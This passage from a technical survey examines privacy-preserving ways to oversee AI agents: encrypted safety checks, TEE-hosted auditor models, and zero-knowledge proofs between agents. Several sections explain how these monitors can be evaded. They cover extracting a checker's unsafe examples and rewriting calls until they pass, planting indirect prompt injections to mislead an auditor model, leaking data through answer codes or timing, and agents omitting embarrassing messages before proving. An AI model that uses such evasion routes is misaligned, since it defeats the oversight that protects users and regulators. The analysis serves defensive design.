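Scoring an encrypted call against 16 unsafe examples, with 256 numbers in each vector, took 0.176 seconds on one thread of an ordinary processor. The same scoring without encryption took about 19 millionths of a second, so encryption makes this step roughly 9,000 times slower.

Ana would hardly notice the delay, most of which comes from turning the text into numbers on her side. The whole check took 0.66 seconds on average, excluding network time. Each check sends about 0.33 megabytes to the service and gets 0.13 back. An agent that made 1,000 calls an hour would wait about 11 minutes of that hour and exchange about 460 megabytes.

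### What Ana still has to trust

The controller reads everything, so Ana has to trust whoever runs it. It can run on her own computer or with a hosting company. Her agent's provider can read as much as before, since SealCall hides data only from the auditor. The auditor can still see when checks happen and how many there are. If it can also see what the agent does next, it may be able to work out some of the verdicts.

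Luo and colleagues assume that the audit service is semi-honest and will therefore do the agreed calculation. A dishonest service could encrypt a row of zeros and return them as the similarities. The controller would decrypt them, find nothing above 0.7, and release the message. Luo and colleagues suggest adding a way to verify the calculation. The controller could also mix in test calls that it knows should score highly, because the service can't tell an encrypted test from a real call. These tests would take longer to expose a service that cheats once in a thousand calls than one that always cheats.

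The controller may not need the service at all. Ana's computer already does the slow part of the check, and if it had the 16 unsafe examples, it could finish almost instantly without sending anything out. A specialist might keep the examples on a server to avoid giving them away, but SealCall's controller can extract them. In the three-number example, if it submits (1, 0, 0) as a query, it gets back the similarities 0.8 and 0, which are the first numbers of the two unsafe examples. Two more queries reveal the rest. With 256 numbers per vector, it would need 256 queries, or about 45 seconds of scoring.

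Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and point to protocols that would return only a final answer. An encrypted service would be much easier to justify if it used such a protocol, or if its scoring model were too large to download. Luo and colleagues argue for specialists partly because specialists gather knowledge of threats across many customers, but a specialist that sees only ciphertexts would still have trouble doing this because it can't recognise new attacks.

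### A user who does not want to be checked

SealCall suits someone like Ana, who wants to know when her agent is about to make a mistake. A fraudster could extract the unsafe examples and rewrite each call until it passed, or change the controller to ignore the verdict. The service would not know, because it never learns the verdict. Like AudAgent, SealCall would give a regulator no evidence about a dishonest user.

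Min and colleagues address a user of this kind in a different setting, where a company runs a language model on encrypted prompts. The company can't read the prompts or the responses, so it cannot tell when someone submits a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. Their system, HE-Guardrail, runs the safety check under encryption as well and uses the encrypted verdict to choose what the user receives:

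Z = g·Y + (1 − g)·R + noise

Y is the model's response, R is a stock refusal, and g is the verdict, which is close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one. The user gets the response if g is 1 and the refusal if g is 0.

HE-Guardrail adds noise because g is only approximate. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of four words, its response is the first word, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the refusal is the fourth, (0, 0, 0, 1). If g is 0.01 instead of 0, the user decrypts (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99). The largest number is in the refusal's position, but the leftover 0.01 reveals the blocked response. To hide it, HE-Guardrail adds random numbers larger than the leftover whenever it blocks a prompt.

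This user can't override the verdict because the suppressed response never arrives in usable form. This protection works only when the server produces the content to be withheld. In SealCall, the user's side already has the message and can send it without the server.

HE-Guardrail also shows that a server can run a much richer check than comparing vectors. One version runs all of Llama Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Across the three safety checks that Min and colleagues tested, encrypted and ordinary verdicts agreed 99.7% of the time. They used two H200 chips, which are expensive data-centre processors, for a fairly small target model with 8 billion parameters. The safety check added no delay, but only because the model's own response took longer.

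Llama Guard reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks modestly, from 11.0% to 7.1%, and wrongly rejected 1.8% of harmless prompts. The other two checks barely changed the success rate. Against attacks spread over several messages, Llama Guard reduced the rate only from 16.3% to 16.2%. A company that could read the conversations might have staff review suspicious ones, but a company using HE-Guardrail doesn't even know which user had a prompt blocked.

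### AgentCrypt: keeping secrets from the agents themselves

Encryption can also protect Ana's diagnosis from her agent's counterparties. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, assume that agents will sometimes leak whatever they can read, and so try to keep them from handling readable secrets. Their design, from the bank J.P. Morgan, has four levels:

| Level | What the system protects | Who can read the result |
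|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Anyone who receives it |
| 2 | Data that an agent retrieves | People whose role allows them to see that item |
| 3 | Results that an agent calculates from the data | People allowed to see every item used in the calculation |
| 4 | Data that stays encrypted during the calculation | People with the right key |

Level 4 uses homomorphic encryption. Karthikeyan and colleagues have since revised the levels, most recently in May 2026, and now include homomorphic encryption as an option within level 3.

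At level 2, every cell in a database has a tag listing who may read it. Suppose the clinic tags Ana's diagnosis for her and her doctors only, and the insurer persuades the clinic's agent to fetch it. The software that fetches the cell encrypts it before the agent receives it, so the agent can pass on only a ciphertext that the insurer can't read. An agent that has been tricked or has misunderstood the request can't skip the encryption because it doesn't control that step.

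In tests of level 4, agents chose the right data and the right calculation in more than 85% of scenarios. They picked the wrong database in 5.5% and the wrong calculation in 4%. Karthikeyan and colleagues report that privacy held in every case, including the failures. That result follows largely from the design, and it depends on the tags. When they removed tags and made 120 requests for the affected cells, the system refused them all. But if the clinic had wrongly tagged Ana's diagnosis as readable by insurers, the system would have followed that tag. Her mailbox has no tagged cells, so someone would first have to find and tag the sensitive sentences.

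Homomorphic encryption is practical here for sums but slow for anything involving comparisons. Sorting 50 encrypted values took about 150 seconds on a small cloud server.

AgentCrypt is mainly a way to control access, but one version adds a monitor. A "compliance agent" sits between the agent that talks to the user and the agent that handles the data, where it logs requests and rejects improper ones. It blocked requests for another named person's information, but allowed questions about who had the highest or lowest value in a database, even though its instructions described these as privacy violations. The compliance agent has its own key, which it uses to decrypt each result before encrypting it again for the next agent, so it can read the data that passes through it.

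## Agentic Witnessing: an auditor inside sealed hardware

A language model might be able to tell whether Ana had permitted a disclosure, which SealCall could not, but whoever runs the model can normally read whatever it reads. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading the data inside. The model examines the private data there and gives an outsider only very short answers, such as true or false.

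Rowstron, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, designed the system to audit datasets and code. In the paper's main example, the organizers of a scientific conference want to know whether a team's software does what the team's paper claims, but the team does not want to publish the software. The paper does not apply the method to records of AI agents' actions, so using it to check on Ana's agent would extend the method.

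### From sealed program to signed answer

The system has three parties: an owner with private data, a verifier with questions about it, and an auditor, which is a program in the TEE that uses a language model. The owner and the verifier both have to trust the auditor, so its code is public.

1. The owner signs a ticket that limits the session, for example to 40 questions and 50 look-ups per question, and starts the auditor in a TEE.
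2. The auditor creates a new pair of cryptographic keys. The hardware signs an attestation that contains a hash of the auditor's program, its public key and the ticket.
3. The owner hashes every file and gives the auditor a signed list of the hashes. If the owner changes a file later, the audit stops.
4. The verifier compares the attestation with the published program, then sends the auditor a question.
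5. The auditor lists, searches and reads files until its model reaches an answer.
6. A filter lets out only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The owner signs the answer and a hash of the exchange that led to it, and the auditor signs a certificate for the verifier.

The auditor writes down its reasons but encrypts them so that only the owner, not the verifier, can read them. The owner can disclose them later if, for example, a court case depends on the audit.

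An attestation shows only that a TEE started with certain code and that this code had the hardware sign a certain message, according to Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues in *Confidential Computing Proofs*. Somebody still has to read the code and decide whether it does the right thing. Otsuka and colleagues make a similar point about attested identities for agents, which authenticate "the container and not the content". If the auditor misreads a file, its wrong answer will still carry a valid signature.

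### The tests on 21 codebases

Rowstron took 21 computer science papers with published software, treated the software as private, and had the system answer five broad questions about each. The verifier, also an AI agent, broke each broad question into smaller ones, used the auditor's answers to decide what to ask next, and summarized the results. Rowstron then repeated the audits, pairing each codebase with the wrong paper.

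| Broad question | With the right paper | With a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code do what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype |
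| Is its cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable |

The system rejected every wrong paper. With the right papers, it gave five unexpected answers about whether the code matched the paper or had produced the paper's results. Rowstron thinks all five were correct. For example, one team's published code lacked the Linux kernel changes that its paper described.

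The system was much less consistent about the quality of the code. Those answers should not depend on which paper the verifier has, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed when the paper changed. Rowstron gives the figure as under 20%, which is right only as a share of all 105 answers.

Nobody checked every answer by hand, so the tests do not give an accuracy rate. As a control, Rowstron gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the code and the papers. It disputed 11 of the 105 results, all of them about quality. In one case, the auditor had called a codebase complete, but the tool found that the source files were empty skeletons. The tool used the same language model as the auditor and had access to its answers, so the two may have made some of the same mistakes.

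An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. When Rowstron had the system audit its own code, simple factual questions, such as whether a certain folder existed, took between 16 seconds and about two minutes. The paper does not report what an audit costs. The system would be fast enough to help with a dispute in March about what Ana's agent did in January, but too slow to check every message before it goes out.

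Rowstron emulated the TEE and its attestation in the tests because the test computer's processor lacked the necessary features. The auditor sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model running on Google's computers. With private data, this would hide the files from the verifier but not from Google. A smaller model could run entirely inside the TEE, but Rowstron expects it to perform worse.

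### What 20 answers can give away

A verifier could use the answers to extract the data a little at a time. Because there are four possible answers, each carries at most 2 bits of information, so for K questions

leakage ≤ K × log₂ 4 = 2K bits

Forty questions can therefore reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to reconstruct a secret such as a 256-bit encryption key. But four such sessions could reveal up to 320 bits, so the owner needs a total limit that covers repeated sessions and verifiers who might share their answers. A limit of 40 questions may also be too low for a thorough audit, since seven of the 21 audits used more.

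Far fewer than 80 bits can expose a person. Suppose a provider has records of 1,048,576 customers, one of whom has complained to a newspaper, and the verifier wants to know which one. The auditor answers only yes or no, and the verifier may ask 20 questions. The verifier asks whether the customer is in the first half of the list, then the first half of what remains, and so on. Twenty answers carry at most 20 bits, which is just enough to identify the customer because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If the auditor could also answer "unsure" and "error", and the verifier got it to use all four answers as a code, ten questions would be enough.

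A limit on questions effectively prevents someone from copying a large body of data. The eighty bits from one session equal about ten characters of ordinary text, too few to reconstruct Ana's mailbox. But the limit doesn't prevent a harmful question such as "Does Ana have cancer?", which needs only one answer.

Someone therefore has to control which questions the verifier may ask. Rowstron suggests the owner could approve them in advance. This makes sense when a company wants to protect its code, but a company under investigation would have a reason to refuse the most useful questions. An independent adjudicator, like the one Chan and colleagues propose for opening identifiable records, would be better.

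The time an answer takes can also reveal information, because a slow answer may mean the auditor found a lot to read. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. At 20 minutes each, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

### Text that misleads the auditor

The owner can try to cheat by hiding an instruction in a file, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Rowstron accepts that the system cannot prevent it, because the auditor has to read the files.

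The system relies on deterrence instead. The owner must commit to a fixed set of files before the audit begins and sign a record of what the auditor read, so a successful trick leaves signed evidence. Rowstron used two automated tools to check the protocol, including its guarantee that an owner cannot later disown this record. The tools did not check whether the model's answers are right, and the paper reports no test with a planted instruction.

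The record deters a dishonest owner only if someone eventually examines it. The owner holds the record and normally keeps it private, so a verifier who receives a clean result may never have a reason to demand it. The verifier can ask the auditor whether the files contain any sign of prompt injection, but the answer comes from the same model that a dishonest owner is trying to fool. In the prototype, the owner also chooses which outside model the auditor uses, and a dishonest owner would presumably choose one that is easy to mislead.

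### Extending the method to Ana's agent

Suppose Ana suspects that her agent told the insurer about her illness. Her provider holds the log, so the provider would be the owner, and a regulator could act as the verifier. The regulator would ask whether any message to the insurer stated or implied the diagnosis that Ana had told her agent to withhold. The auditor would read her instructions, the referral and the messages, and the regulator would get the answer without finding out what illness she has.

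AudAgent and SealCall would struggle with this question. A language model has a reasonable chance of answering it correctly, but Rowstron's results do not show how often it would. Deciding whether a message implies an illness takes judgement, and the system was least consistent on questions of that kind.

An agent's log also raises problems that a codebase does not:

- The hashes show that the provider did not change the log during the audit, but not that the log was complete or genuine to begin with.
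- More people can plant instructions. Only the owner prepares the files in Rowstron's design, but the insurer's agent writes half of its conversation with Ana's agent and could include a line aimed at a future auditor.
- Ana is neither the owner nor the verifier, although the log is about her. The protocol gives her no say in the questions and no copy of the reasons.

The model may also accept the agent's own account of what it did too readily. METR's investigators had this problem when they used a model to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in. Before relying on the auditor for real logs, a regulator could test for this problem by having it read invented logs, some containing disclosures.

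### Private inference at Apple and Meta

Rowstron only emulated the hardware, but companies already run language models for the public in sealed or attested systems, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute. These systems offer private inference, in which a model answers requests that the company running it should not be able to read.

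Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple launched its service in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than a phone or laptop can run. Apple says it left out the tools that engineers normally use to log in to a server and inspect a running program (quoted in Gruber, 2024). It also promised to publish the software image of every version it puts into use so that outside researchers can examine it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

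The service first ran only on Apple's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that the service will also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), for demanding work such as complex reasoning and tool use by agents. This suggests that a capable auditor model could run inside a TEE, which would remove the need to send private files to an outside model.

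Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated in October 2026) describes how WhatsApp can summarise messages or suggest replies. The user's phone first obtains an anonymous credential, proving that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. It sets up the connection through a relay run by another company, so Meta does not learn the user's IP address at that stage. The phone then checks the TEE's attestation against a log kept by Cloudflare, and sends the messages only if the log lists the software in the TEE. The TEE keeps no messages after the session.

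Researchers can inspect the programs that Meta runs and confirm which version of a model processed a message, but they can't study how the model behaves because Meta keeps its models and their instructions private. This may be acceptable for a summary that the user can compare with the original messages. It would work poorly for an auditor, because a regulator who can't see the auditor's reasons would at least want to test its model.

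Some text also has to leave the TEE. If a WhatsApp user's question needs current information, the model sends a readable search query through Meta's systems to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, limits each request to five queries of 100 characters, and lets users turn search off. Even so, 500 characters can hold about 4,000 bits, 50 times as much as Rowstron's auditor could reveal in 40 answers. Ana's agent also has to release information, because it can't book her appointment without telling the clinic who she is.

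### Abuse that the operator cannot see

A company that cannot read its customers' requests cannot investigate them for abuse in the usual way. Meta's anonymous credentials work only a limited number of times, so Meta can slow down someone who floods the service, even without knowing who they are. Meta also runs models inside the TEE to classify requests. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, lists an "Output Guard" model among the parts it examined in its review of the message summary feature.

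These checks can presumably block a harmful request or answer, but Meta has designed the system so that the company cannot learn their results. The system even hides how much data passes to and from the classifiers, in case somebody could infer the result from that. Meta therefore can't find and remove a group of accounts working together, as Anthropic's staff did with Clio. Apple's announcement of its expansion does not mention how it deals with abuse.

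Meta looks for scams on WhatsApp with a model that runs on the user's device. It publishes the model so that researchers can check that it looks only for scams, and collects performance statistics through TEEs. On-device detection can warn a potential victim without showing the conversation to anyone else. Like AudAgent, it is much less useful against a dishonest user.

A TEE could be designed to give the operator more information, such as a weekly count of blocked requests or the identity of an account after ten serious alerts. Either would help with oversight, but users would have to trust the rule for raising alerts, and false alarms could expose an innocent person. The privacy of these services depends on what their designers allow the TEE to release as well as on the hardware.

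### How far to trust the hardware

Chip makers do not claim that TEEs withstand every attack. According to Meta, which uses AMD processors, AMD treats some side-channel attacks as outside the scope of its protection. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers a secret from indirect signs, such as which parts of the processor's fast memory a program has used. Customers have to defend against the excluded attacks themselves, for example by writing software that does not give such signs.

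Meta acknowledges that the Nvidia GPU model it uses does not encrypt its memory or its links to other GPUs, so someone with the right equipment might be able to intercept data there. Meta says that the chip's packaging and the speed of the connections make this hard, and that nobody currently sells equipment to tap the links. Newer Nvidia hardware can encrypt these links.

Meta also acknowledges that, in certain circumstances, researchers have bypassed TEE protections from the host machine. It responds by tracking new attacks, guarding its data centres and making it hard to direct a particular user's request to a compromised machine. It does not try to defend against a chip maker that colludes with an attacker.

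Mistakes in the surrounding software can matter as much as flaws in the chip. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems and describes fixes. Eight of the problems were serious enough that attackers might have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees. The audit shows that outside review is valuable and that even a company with a large security team can easily get such a system wrong.

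To avoid depending on a single maker, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent suppliers about which software is running on parts that could leak users' data if compromised. It also keeps a permanent list of the Google machines it uses, and does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop side-channel attacks. These measures make an attack harder, but Ana still has to trust several companies whose hardware she cannot examine.

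The argument for TEEs is that they are fast enough to be practical. Russinovich and colleagues put the extra computing time at less than 10%, though they work at Microsoft, which sells TEE services. Encryption slowed SealCall's scoring far more. Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trusted hardware, but Russinovich and colleagues estimate that producing one takes several orders of magnitude more work than the computation it proves. Answering the question about Ana's diagnosis requires running an ordinary language model on ordinary text, which a TEE can do.

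This seems a good trade-off when the main danger is a curious employee or an auditor who copies files, since neither is likely to attack a processor. It is a worse one when the data would interest a government, or when the company under audit keeps the machine in its own building. A company that extracted the signing key from its own chip could forge an attestation for an audit that never took place. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that verifiers accept only chips installed in a data centre they trust. Ana's provider should therefore not host the machine that audits it.

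## Zero-knowledge proofs about what agents send each other

Sealed hardware requires Ana to trust the chip makers, while a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. Proving that a language model ran correctly is still very slow, but a proof about a single number takes milliseconds, so agents could use such proofs in place of some of what they now tell one another in plain text.

Suppose the clinic's agent is checking whether Ana's insurance covers the €200 fee for a first visit. Ana's agent could forward her policy, but that would reveal the full amount of her cover and much else. It could also answer yes, but Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives three reasons not to rely on such an answer: someone may have planted text that tricks the agent into saying yes, language models make mistakes with numbers, and a chat message does not commit the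 agent to an exact claim that others can check later. In Gopalakrishna's system, the agent sends a proof that the statement is true without revealing the amount.

### Hiding a number and proving something about it

The agent first makes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The clinic can't see the number inside, and the agent can't change it later. Gopalakrishna uses Pedersen commitments, which have the form C = vG + rH. Here v is the private value, r is a random number, and G and H are fixed public values. A toy version with ordinary numbers is

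C = 2^v × 3^r mod 23

where "mod 23" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let v be Ana's cover in hundreds of euros. If her cover is €500 and the agent picks r = 4, then C = 16, and the agent sends the clinic that number. A cover of €100 with r = 10 would also give 16, and so would any other amount up to €1,000 with the right r, so the 16 reveals nothing. With numbers this small, the agent could work out another pair and cheat. Real systems use numbers more than 70 digits long, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

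The clinic can now subtract its fee without opening the commitment. The fee is two hundred euros, so the clinic divides 16 by 2² and gets 4. This is a commitment to the difference between the cover and the fee, which is 3. The agent has to prove that this hidden difference is not negative.

To do so, it writes the difference in binary, as 1 + 2 × 1, and commits to each digit separately. With suitable random numbers, the two commitments are 18 and 6. The clinic checks that 18 × 6² leaves a remainder of 4, which confirms that the digits add up to the right difference. If each digit is 0 or 1, the difference must lie between 0 and 3. If Ana's cover had been only €100, the difference would have been −1. In this arithmetic the exponents start again at 0 after 10, so −1 becomes 10, which is too large to write with two binary digits.

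The agent still has to show that each digit is 0 or 1. If the 18 hides a 1, dividing the 18 by 2 leaves 9, which is 3 raised to a power that only the agent knows (here, 2). The agent can prove that it knows this power as follows.

1. It picks another random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 3⁵, which is 13.
2. The clinic replies with a random challenge, 7.
3. The agent computes 5 + 7 × 2 = 19, which becomes 8 when the exponents wrap round, and sends 8.
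4. The clinic checks that 3⁸ and 13 × 9⁷ leave the same remainder. Both leave 6.

The clinic can't work out the secret power from the 8, because it doesn't know the 5. An agent that did not know the power could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The clinic would learn from this exchange that the digit is 1, so the full proof covers both possibilities at once and lets the agent fake either one but not both.

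In practice the agent computes the challenge itself instead of receiving it from the clinic. It hashes the earlier steps together with the details of the request, so the whole proof fits in one message and works only for that request. This step is easy to get wrong. Solana Foundation (2025) disclosed that a program on the Solana blockchain had left one component out of the hash, which could have let a skilled attacker forge proofs and create unlimited tokens. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* describes an earlier flaw in the same program, reported that April, that also allowed forged proofs, though nobody is known to have exploited it. In both cases the mathematics was sound and the error was in the code, which users also had to trust.

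### The gateway between the agents

Gopalakrishna's gateway is a small proof-checking program with no language model, so no prompt can make it accept a false proof. For Ana's booking, the gateway would give the clinic's agent a single-use number tied to that booking and to one exact statement. A separate program that holds Ana's data would make the commitment and the proof. The gateway would check the proof, add an entry to a hash-chained log, and confirm the statement to the clinic's agent. The log would contain the commitment but not the amount. The random number in the commitment protects the amount from guessing, as a salt protects a hash.

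The statements come from a registry that a governance team signs. If agents could write their own statements, a compromised agent could register a limit so loose that it always passed. The design allows ranges, upper and lower limits, membership in a list, and combinations of these. Gopalakrishna has measured only limits and ranges so far.

The gateway works with MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. Neither protocol has a place for a proof, so Gopalakrishna proposes a standard attachment that fits into an MCP tool call or an A2A message. The gateway refuses any request that needs a proof but arrives without one.

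The main setting is a single company whose departments should not see all of one another's data. In the case study, a trading agent proves to a risk agent that a client's order is within a $10 million limit without revealing that it is worth $7.35 million. Ana's case involves two companies, which would have to agree on who signs the statements and who runs the gateway. Gopalakrishna says the proofs would work the same way between companies but does not resolve the legal and identity questions.

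### Speed and size

Gopalakrishna built two versions. One proves each binary digit separately, much like the toy example, and is easy to inspect. The other uses Bulletproofs, a method that compresses the proof. These are the median results for one range statement about a number of up to 32 binary digits, which is enough for about €43 million in cents:

| Version | Proof size | Time to make | Time to check |
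|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 608 bytes | 6.2 milliseconds | 1.0 milliseconds |
| Digit by digit | 28.3 kilobytes | 749 milliseconds | 766 milliseconds |

The tests ran on one virtual processor core with 4 GB of memory. The slow version took about 1.5 seconds from looking up the statement to writing the log entry. Gopalakrishna only estimates the total for the fast version, at about 7 milliseconds plus the time to send and store data. At that speed, an agent making 1,000 checks an hour would spend about seven seconds on them, compared with 11 minutes with SealCall.

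An upper limit takes more work to prove than the table suggests, because a negative number is also below $10 million. The trading agent therefore needs a second range proof to show that the order is not negative. Ana's agent needs only one range proof, because any number above the fee is positive.

The system rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for a different request, unsigned statements and 2,000 random forgery attempts. It also detected an edited log entry. Gopalakrishna acknowledges that the forgery test only checks the code, and that the method's security rests on earlier mathematical work.

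As with Rowstron's auditor, repeated questions can reveal far more than a single answer. The clinic could use 14 questions to find any cover up to €10,000 to the nearest euro. A signed registry helps here too, if it fixes the fees the clinic may ask about. The gateway also sees who requests which proof and when, and a request about the fee for chemotherapy would be revealing whatever the answer.

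### A valid proof about a false number

Suppose Ana's cover is €100, but her agent reads last year's policy and commits to €500. The proof is valid because €500 is more than the €200 fee, so the clinic treats Ana and later finds out that the insurer will pay only half. The proof did not show that the committed number was Ana's actual cover. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a bigger obstacle than the computation needed to make proofs. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) proposed such proofs for agents earlier but only estimated their computing requirements by simulation. Gopalakrishna says the paper does not address this gap.

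Gopalakrishna's preferred remedy is for the insurer to make and sign the commitment. Ana's agent would then never handle the amount, so it could not alter or reveal it. Alternatively, the insurer could send the agent the amount with a signature that covers the commitment. Gopalakrishna says this would not require changes to the source's systems, but an insurer that does not already sign its data would have to start.

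Zero-knowledge proofs of age already work from signed data. ISRG's *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials* explains how someone could prove a fact about a digital driving licence without showing the licence. This is possible because the authority that issued the licence has signed its contents. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* uses such proofs to tell a website only whether a visitor is old enough. Biometric Update reported in April 2026 that the Commission wanted its age verification app available to citizens by the end of the year, but that the proofs were not yet ready on iPhones.

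Checking a signature inside a proof takes longer than comparing two numbers. For one system that works with existing identity documents, eID Privacy (2025) cites 1.17 seconds to make a proof and 0.68 seconds to check it on a phone. That would be fast enough for booking an appointment but slow for an agent that makes thousands of calls.

If the insurer will not cooperate, Ana's agent might still prove what the insurer's website showed. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes "web proofs", in which a notary takes part in the encrypted connection and signs a commitment to what the website sent, without being able to read it. The clinic has to trust the notary not to collude with Ana's side.

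Gopalakrishna also proposes linking the proof to an attestation from a TEE. Each would contain a hash that depends on the other, so nobody could swap in an attestation or a proof from elsewhere. The registry would name the one program allowed to make the proof. Gopalakrishna tested this with a mock attestation authority whose secret anyone can derive, so the tests show that the parts fit together but not that they would be secure on real hardware. A real attestation would identify the program that made the commitment but not prove that the program had received the right number. The program would need its own encrypted connection to the insurer to prove that.

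Even genuine data can mislead. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) study certificates that a language model issues after reading someone's bank or shopping records. They warn that people could make purchases just to influence the result. Similarly, Ana could buy extra cover the day before she books and cancel it the day after. Her proof would be valid and the insurer's signature genuine, but the clinic might still not get paid.

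### Jing and Qi: hiding messages from the auditor

The gateway hides Ana's cover from the clinic. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) instead describes a way to hide agents' messages from an outside auditor. The two agents exchange their full messages over MCP, so the insurer's agent would read whatever Ana's agent told it. After the conversation, each agent can send the auditor a proof about its messages. The proof is meant to let the auditor verify the messages' format, the number of each type, and how many tokens the agent used. Token counts matter because many AI companies charge by the token.

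Jing and Qi's published design does less than this. They describe a proof of token use but do not show how it would work. The proof they set out in detail checks that each message has the right format, counts the messages of each of eight types, and publishes a hash of each message. It handles messages of at most 64 bytes, which is shorter than most sentences.

The agents make their proofs after the conversation, so proving does not slow it down. In tests with eight messages and three language models, Jing and Qi report an overhead of less than 4.14%, though one passage of their paper attributes this figure to making the proofs and another to checking them. Unlike Bulletproofs, their method needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates the system's public parameters. Anyone who kept the secret values from that step could forge proofs.

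A more serious problem is that Jing and Qi do not salt the hashes, so an auditor could identify a short message by guessing it and comparing hashes. The system even fails Jing and Qi's own definition of privacy, which requires that an attacker who chooses two messages and receives a proof about one of them be unable to tell which. Without a salt, the attacker can hash both messages and see which hash fits the proof.

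The auditor also faces a version of the source-integrity gap. A valid proof shows that the counts match the messages behind the hashes, but an agent could leave out an embarrassing message before making the proof. Comparing both agents' hashes would expose the omission unless the agents had agreed on it. With these repairs, the system could help two companies settle a bill without showing an auditor their messages, but it would not help Ana keep her diagnosis from the insurer.

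### Which questions can become exact statements

A monitor can use either kind of proof only if it can write its question as an exact statement. Some questions about Ana's agent fit this form much better than others:

| Question | Can it be exact? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent stay within its spending limit? | Yes | A complete list of payments |
| Did it write only to the clinic and the insurer? | Yes | A complete list of recipients |
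| Did it send the insurer only her name, policy number and preferred slot? | Yes, if every message is a form with fixed fields | No other way to reach the insurer |
| Did it imply what illness she has? | No | What the reader knows and can infer |
| Did the clinic's agent persuade her by deception? | No | What that agent had reason to believe, and how she understood it |

Companies already ask whether an agent sends messages only to permitted recipients. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may send orders only to approved vendors, a rule that software can enforce by checking each vendor's ID against a list. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a vendor was on the list without naming the vendor.

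*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how many rules are exact enough. Hong and colleagues examined 126 rules for agents that handle customer service, control a car's functions or work with medical records, and judged that ordinary software could enforce 93 of them (74%). The rest concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. Hong and colleagues did not use zero-knowledge proofs, and some of their methods, such as asking the user to confirm, involve no fact that an agent could prove. By their figures, about half of the rules needed only a check on the tool call itself, which is closer to what a proof can do.

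The share would probably be lower for a personal assistant like Ana's. Of the 80 sets of safety tests that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 55 were for general-purpose agents, and none of those 55 sets stated general rules precise enough to verify. It is much easier to list in advance what an airline's booking agent must not do than to do the same for an agent with access to someone's whole mailbox.

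Sometimes a monitor can replace a vague rule with an exact one. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rule against offering compensation unless the customer asks could become a block on the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". This is easy to check, but a customer who asks for "my money back" would not get any. Ana could likewise replace "do not reveal my diagnosis" with a form that has fields only for her name, policy number and slot. Her agent could not then explain an urgent case to the insurer, even if she wanted it to.

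Checks for deception are harder to replace in this way. Suppose the clinic's agent tells Ana's agent that only one slot is left this month and that she would be unwise to wait. The first claim is exact, and the clinic could prove it from a signed copy of its diary. The second might be honest medical advice or a sales tactic, and the diary doesn't show which. A language model could be used to classify the remark, but Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes as the time needed to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters ran correctly. That proof would show only that the model had labelled the remark deceptive, and the label could be wrong. For such questions, the clinic and Ana would need to agree on someone whose judgement they trust, and a proof could then start from that person's signed answer.

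## Checks that depend on human judgement: a limit on zero-knowledge oversight

Somebody has to judge whether a message to the insurer hinted at Ana's illness, and any proof about it has to rely on that judgement. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether a verifier can check such a claim without seeing the private data behind it. They prove that no method can do this in every case, but show that it becomes possible if whoever supplies the judgement signs it.

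### Claims that rest on outside answers

In computer science, an oracle is an outside source of answers, such as a physician, a laboratory or the web. A program can query an oracle and use the answer, but can't inspect how the oracle produced it.

Chiesa and colleagues give two examples. In the first, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and drafts a fitness-for-duty assessment, which an occupational physician reviews. The employer needs to know whether the employee is fit to work at heights, but should not see the records. In the second, an AI system has designed a drug candidate, and a possible business partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. That evidence requires a laboratory test. To run the test itself, the partner would need a sample, and it could use the sample to work out the molecule's structure, the trade secret.

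Both claims have the same form. There is some private data w for which

D^f(x, w) = 1

Here x is the public conclusion, such as "fit to work at heights", together with whatever identifies the employee. The witness w is the private data, in this case the medical records. D is the checking procedure, which queries the oracle f and outputs 1 if the answers support the conclusion. The AI system is the prover and knows w, while the employer is the verifier and knows only x.

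Unlike the comparison of Ana's cover with the clinic's fee, a physician's opinion does not break down into small steps that a program could prove.

### What the theorem rules out

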